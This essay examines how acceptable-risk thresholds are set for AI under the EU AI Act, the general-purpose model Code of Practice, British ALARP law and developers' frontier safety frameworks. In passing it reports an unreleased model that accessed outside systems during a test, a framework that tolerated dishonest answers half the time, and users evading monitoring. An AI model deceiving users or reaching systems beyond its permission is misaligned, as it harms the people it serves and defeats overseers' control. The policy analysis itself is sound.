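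The risk-management draft applies throughout a system's life and covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety (StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*). It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to DIN's summary, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 also left that decision to the manufacturer, which was one of the Commission's objections in 2010. The Commission may object less this time, because Article 9 explicitly calls for a judgment of acceptability. No single number could cover hiring software, exam marking and lift controls, but standards for particular uses could set limits for some of them.

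Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should make these choices. Most members of these bodies come from industry and have little experience with human rights, and civil-society groups often can't afford to take part. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure these bodies develop AI standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

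### Acceptance criteria for general-purpose models

Article 9 covers AI systems built for particular high-risk uses. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission.

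Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), each company that signs decides for itself how much systemic risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company must do this in advance, using measurable tiers based on what a model can do. One tier might begin where a model can carry out a sophisticated cyberattack without human help. The company compares each model with these tiers and should release it only if every systemic risk is acceptable. The company can't easily relax its criteria just before a launch, but the procedure doesn't require it to set strict ones.

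According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, companies must also justify their approach and include safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that may fail. Suppose a tier begins where a model completes half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the company must treat a model that scores 40 percent as having reached the tier, because better prompting might reveal more ability. Safeguards need a margin too, because if a filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests instead of the 99 percent the company assumed, five times as many get through as expected.

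A measurable criterion can still be weak. In August 2025, xAI's framework allowed a model to give dishonest answers up to half the time on one benchmark. The Code tries to limit such choices with the general principle that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. It also requires companies to decide who owns each risk internally, who oversees it, who monitors it and who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

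The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand a company's documents, test its model, and require it to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum level of risk. To act against a company for accepting too much risk, the Commission would have to argue that the company's criteria were so weak that it had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly.

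### Cost, proof and very small risks

ALARP explicitly takes cost into account but weights the comparison in favour of safety. The medical-device rules exclude cost unless it affects the balance of benefit and risk, and it is unclear whether Article 9 allows cost to be considered. Under the Code, a company may well consider cost when it chooses its tiers, but it can't use cost to justify releasing a model that exceeds them. For a model below the unacceptable tiers, the state-of-the-art principle partly serves the same purpose as relevant good practice in Britain. A company can't use either the tiers or this principle to work out how much an extra safeguard is worth.

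The burden of proof under British law and the AI Act is more similar than the wording suggests. A British employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and an AI provider has to document its risk management before selling a high-risk system. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, the authority has to show why that was not enough. The draft standard may protect providers less than they hope, because following it would show that they had objective criteria but not that the criteria were strict enough. Under the Code, the company also has to justify its criteria, but the Commission has to find the weakness in them, usually knowing less about the model than the company does.

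The 2012 annexes treated very small risks most strictly, because they set no cutoff below which a risk could be ignored. The manufacturer has to weigh the total risk from all of a device's hazards against its benefit, which avoids the problem of ignoring risks one at a time. In Britain the duty to reduce small risks also remains, although inspectors rarely enforce it and courts disregard trivial risks.

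Article 9 requires the overall risk to be acceptable too, but it may be slightly more lenient about individual hazards. The 2021 draft covered "any" remaining risk from each hazard, but the final text covers only the "relevant" remaining risk, so a provider could argue that a trivial risk is not relevant. Member state governments had wanted to limit the duty to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded rare catastrophes as well as trivial risks, but the final text does not include that limit.

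The Act's main exemption for small risks comes earlier, when systems are classified. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, most smart-home appliances fall outside the high-risk rules if a failure would only cause discomfort or a higher energy bill. The rules do cover software that adjusts a gas boiler to save fuel, because a fault could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. This de minimis rule depends on the kind of harm and sets no probability threshold.

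The Code has a cutoff based on capability, and each company applies it only to its own models. If ten companies each accepted an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of causing the same kind of catastrophe, the public would face a yearly risk of about one in 100, even though every company had met its own criteria.

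## Acceptable risk for the most capable AI models

The Code of Practice lets each developer decide how much systemic risk from its models is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) compares the two main ways a developer can express that decision. A risk threshold sets a probability and severity of harm that the developer must not exceed. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as helping a novice make a known chemical weapon, and requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

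Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds in principle. A risk threshold refers directly to the harm people want to avoid, and a company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without a common unit, it might set one capability threshold a hundred times more dangerous than another and not notice. But companies can test what a model can do, whereas they can only estimate its risk, with few past incidents to go on. Their paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

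### From a risk to a capability

Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If 20 groups a year would use the model to attempt one, it may raise each group's chance of success by no more than:

0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

If safeguards kept out 99 percent of these groups, the model would help only 0.2 groups a year on average, and it could raise each group's chance of success by up to 1 in 2,000 without exceeding the limit. So the capability a company can safely release depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well the safeguards work. No laboratory trial could measure such a small increase, so the company has to pick a task it can test, such as planning one step of the procedure, and judge what score corresponds to the limit.

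*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises existing capability thresholds for often neglecting information about the threat. These thresholds mainly establish that a harm is possible, without estimating how likely it is.

The right limit also depends on which harms it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. The limit also depends on the period over which harm is counted. An AI company that counts only harm within 12 months, to match its business cycle, would miss the harm from a weapons programme that takes several years.

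*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far 166 experts agreed with 98 statements in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, the experts favored almost exactly the British framework. They wanted one level above which risk is unacceptable (mean score 1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and between the two they wanted companies to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90).

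The experts' support may be weaker than it looks. They were neutral (0.02) on whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold, and the survey paper acknowledges that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Experts from private companies were also roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the other experts mildly supported the idea.

### Numbers for catastrophic harm

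Most existing thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" for biological weapons identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable models, define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. HSE's criterion for chemical sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency as well.

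Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm that AI adds through cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from each success, then take the difference between the results with and without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and compare the added harm with the $1 billion in the California law.

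For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they calculate that a company would have to cut exposure to misuse to about 1.5 percent of what ordinary public access would allow. Public access would therefore add about:

$1 billion ÷ 0.015 = $67 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative. The comparison is also loose, because the California figure refers to one incident and theirs is a yearly total. No one could check afterwards whether a company had kept to the limit, because the estimate of existing losses ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and an extra billion would be too small to detect.

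They also propose a trigger that does not depend on these sums. A developer would have to strengthen safeguards if its model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network using a fixed amount of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both had already crossed this threshold when the proposal appeared.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement. Bad luck can also hide a model's ability, since a model that completes the attack 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of failing all ten runs.

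They found too little evidence to justify any number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they look for an abrupt change in the rate of progress rather than for harm.

### What developers say they will accept

None of the three leading developers' thresholds below gives a maximum probability of catastrophe. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from the 2025 frameworks that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

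| Framework | How it describes the risk | What it compares the risk with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Must stay "below acceptable levels" | Nothing, because it considers the model's absolute risk |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Risk from the industry as a whole, and benefits to the world |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability levels linked to "severe harm" | What other developers are doing |
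| Google DeepMind, 2025 | For cyberattacks, "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI quantifies severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this approach 0 percent on whether it states a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because it attaches no probability to any particular risk. OpenAI's damage figure is at least a hundred times the one in California's law, so companies and legislators can mean very different events when they promise to prevent catastrophe.

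In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that by August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had temporarily paused its largest planned training run of one kind. In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national regulation in the United States. He called for "capability-based" rules, which would leave the level of acceptable risk unstated.

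Anthropic's position has changed more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under early versions of the policy, it also committed to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The "strong argument" is part of the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It expects to meet some of them anyway, including those on weapons that a person with basic technical training could make.

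Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models, in which it must assess the overall risk and explain whether it believes the benefits to the world justify that risk. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request an outside review of these reports (Anthropic).

This comparison of total benefits with total risks is weaker than ALARP. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion and causes expected harm of $10 billion. It passes the comparison, but if a $1 billion safeguard would halve the harm, ALARP would require the safeguard because it costs a fifth of the harm it would prevent. Anthropic also lists particular protections that it will maintain, so it doesn't rely on the comparison alone. But it has no equivalent of the British tolerability limit, and large enough benefits could in principle justify any risk.

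The word "significantly" is also open to dispute, because a large relative increase can be small in absolute terms. Raising a one-in-a-million chance tenfold adds less than one in 100,000. Raising a one-in-100 chance by 10 percent adds one in 1,000, more than a hundred times as much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason.

### When the loss is infinite

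Human extinction is harder to fit into any of these schemes. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the US government's voluntary AI risk framework suggests that risk may be intolerable when "catastrophic risks are present". Read literally, that is a zero-risk rule, because nobody can show that a highly capable model has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

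ALARP does not ease the problem of a harm whose severity appears infinite, although *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that it does. ALARP lets a company stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the severity is treated as infinite, any reduction in the harm's probability has infinite benefit, so no cost is grossly disproportionate. The company would have to pay any price to lower the probability by one in a trillion, and could stop only when no possible measure, including never releasing the model, would lower it further.

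Infinite severity also makes it impossible to compare options by expected loss. A model with a one in two chance of causing extinction and a model with a one in a billion chance both have an infinite expected loss, so they rank as equally bad. Withholding a model also has an infinite expected loss if there is any chance that the model would have helped to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

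One solution is to put a finite value on the harm. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, the lives of eight billion people come to:

8,000,000,000 × £2,264,000 = about £18,000 trillion

A safeguard that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth about £18 billion, and one that reduces it by one in a billion is worth £18 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer could refuse the second safeguard if it cost more than £180 million, so ALARP works again, at least formally.

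The figure is hard to defend. It is roughly 200 times the world's annual output, and it comes from what British people would pay to avoid small risks to themselves. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If future generations contain a million times as many people as are alive now, and each counts equally, even the one-in-a-billion reduction is worth about £18 trillion. The harm is still finite, but no developer could justify refusing a safeguard that had any measurable effect on the risk. Whether ALARP ever lets a developer stop adding safeguards therefore depends mostly on how much future people count, and safety engineers have no special authority to decide that.

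The other solution is to limit the probability separately, whatever the severity. A developer would first have to show that the yearly chance of extinction from its models was below the limit. It could then apply ALARP to the remaining risk, using a finite value or an agreed set of controls. The existing limits for accidents give wildly different results if someone extends them to the death of everyone alive:

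| Rule | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|
| British limit on individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| British societal limit, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch guide line, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The individual limit is too lenient because it doesn't account for everyone dying at once. Applied to extinction, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 100 over a century. The Dutch figure is so small that no evidence could show that a company had met it. Regulators designed both societal limits for accidents at industrial sites, so neither limit can be used to set the figure for extinction.

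A more charitable reading of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is that a company that relies on accepted controls doesn't have to put a value on the harm, so it never has to use an infinite one. This works for scaffolding because regulators and engineers have already settled which controls are enough, but nobody has done so for extinction.

### Too few accidents and too little practice

The most common objection to borrowing limits from older industries is that AI lacks accident records. In 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with people from nuclear power and aviation at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Their account, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports doubts about copying a limit like the one for American aircraft, under which failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The concern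 is that the most capable AI models are new and change constantly, and that people use them for almost anything.

Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. This is a good answer to the claim that regulators must wait for a long record of accidents. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, add that regulators who wait often act only after a disaster. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several serious failures that decade, including the collapse of the Teton Dam.

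Reactor engineers could test pumps and valves and combine their failure rates, but the stages of a biological attack are much harder to test. Suppose an attack has five stages, and experts estimate that attackers who reach a stage have a 50 percent chance of completing it. The attack would then succeed about 3 percent of the time. If the true chance at each stage is 70 percent, it would succeed about 17 percent of the time, more than five times as often. The estimates for each stage are still guesses, but breaking the risk into stages shows where the experts disagree and lets analysts revise one stage when new evidence arrives.

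Developers also have little settled practice to follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, and according to Anterola and colleagues, nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. This shows some agreement about method, but it is much weaker evidence about which safeguards are enough, and the experts in the survey agreed that this remains unclear (1.13). Even a common practice can be negligent, as the House of Lords found in the case of window cleaning.

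*Clear, Compelling Arguments* proposes basing good practice on existing engineering standards. Car makers, for instance, set a required level of reliability for safety functions according to how dangerous a failure would be, and AI companies could agree on similar levels for particular hazards. The paper also proposes that safety cases cover decisions made throughout a model's life, such as what its developers leave out of the training data. It argues that many AI safety cases now rely too heavily on pre-release tests having found no problem, and compares this with aircraft, which are safe because of how engineers designed them and not just because they did not crash in tests.

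This seems a promising way to start, since it doesn't require estimating the chance of extinction. It carries some risk of the ratchet Fingleton described, in which one company's expensive precaution becomes everyone's obligation. For AI, the opposite danger looks greater at the moment, because companies in a race may settle on whatever precautions are cheap and quick.

### People who attack, and people who only bear the risk

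Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but criminals choose when to attack, and someone who finds a way around a safeguard can share it with thousands of others. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its protections will keep working against attackers who continually adapt.

Regulators can still ask for evidence. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to measure, including how often identity checks admit the wrong people and how often users get past monitoring. These rates can change quickly, so a company would have to remeasure them much more often than a chemical plant revises its safety report.

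That answer fails once a company publishes a model's weights, the files that allow anyone to run it. Users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. ALARP normally lets a company accept a risk now and reduce it later if a better control becomes available. A company cannot add controls to copies that other people hold, so it would need to meet a stricter test before publishing the weights.

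Many of the people at risk also gain little from the technology. British regulators already set a stricter limit for the public than for workers. A person in a country with no AI companies could die in a pandemic that an AI model helped start. It is hard to justify the remaining risk to that person on the grounds that another safeguard would have cost a foreign company too much.

A fixed limit addresses part of this complaint because it protects everyone regardless of the company's costs. Outsiders may also benefit from medicines or cheaper services that AI helps to produce. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and a national regulator has no mandate from people abroad. The experts in the survey were more in favour of hearing from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) than from the general public (0.66), although in a global catastrophe these would be the same people.

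### Rivals who will not stop

Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do, and it gives competition as the reason. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This may well be true in some situations, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and each of its rivals can use it too.

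Measuring a model's risk against what rivals already offer creates a similar problem. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 without AI. Releasing one capable model would raise it to 10 in 1,000, and releasing a second, similar model would raise it only to 11 in 1,000, because attackers would already have the first. If two companies each assume the other will release its model, each takes responsibility for an increase of only 1 in 1,000. Together they account for 2 in 1,000, when their models raise the risk by 10 in 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that such reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

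Ordinary industries also face competition, and British law deals with it by imposing the same duty on every employer. The common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose would have the same purpose, but it could not bind a developer in a country that refused to adopt it. Even in nuclear power, the international agency leaves many detailed limits to national authorities.

Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This is better than giving up on the standard, but it works only if someone can check what the others do.

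### Who counts the cost

The expert survey found very strong agreement that conflicts of interest can affect how companies set thresholds (1.54), and nearly as strong agreement that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). British employers have the same incentive to play down risks when they apply ALARP, but the law places the burden of proof on them.

AI developers face much weaker checks than companies in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies usually define acceptable risk in those industries, while AI still relied mainly on companies' own policies. Some of those policies now have legal force, but California's law penalises a developer only for breaking its own policy, according to Anterola and colleagues. A company with a lenient policy can therefore comply easily.

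The choice of which costs to count could matter more than the disproportion factor. Suppose a two-month safety test would delay a model that earns £100 million a day. If the company counts all the delayed revenue, the test costs £6 billion. Even with a factor of 10, the company could refuse it unless it would prevent about 265 expected deaths:

£6 billion ÷ (10 × £2,264,000) = 265

But if customers would use a rival's model for those two months, society loses very little, because the rival gains most of the revenue the developer loses. HSE counts lost production as a cost of safety, which makes sense for a factory whose goods nobody else can supply. A regulator applying ALARP to AI should probably count only what society loses. Otherwise, the developers of the most profitable models would have the weakest safety duties.

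### Strict limits and false precision

There are two good reasons to make the limit for AI stricter than those for industry. Regulators corrected many of their mistakes about railways and chemical plants after accidents, but a catastrophe that ends civilisation would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers' own risk estimates are also more likely to be too low than too high. Both reasons support a wide safety margin, and the second also supports having someone else estimate the risk.

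Critics of numerical limits reply that risk estimates are too poor to compare with any limit. The account of the Paris meeting warns that numbers can hide the value judgments behind them. In the survey, experts were neutral (0.00) on whether a risk threshold should be a strict rule for releasing models, mainly because they did not trust the estimates.

This is a strong objection to treating small differences as meaningful. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the limit is one in a million. A developer whose estimate is one in ten million has not shown that it meets the limit, because the true chance could be one in 100,000. But a developer whose estimate is one in 1,000 has failed, because even the lowest figure in its range is ten times the limit. A limit can therefore rule out the worst cases long before estimates are precise enough to approve the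 others.

Developers still judge how much risk is acceptable when they don't put a number on it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capability thresholds can imply a risk tolerance. A developer that releases a model that scores just below such a threshold has accepted some chance of catastrophe, whether or not it has tried to estimate that chance. If it publishes an estimate, even a range that spans a factor of 10,000, outsiders can at least argue about whether the top of that range is acceptable.
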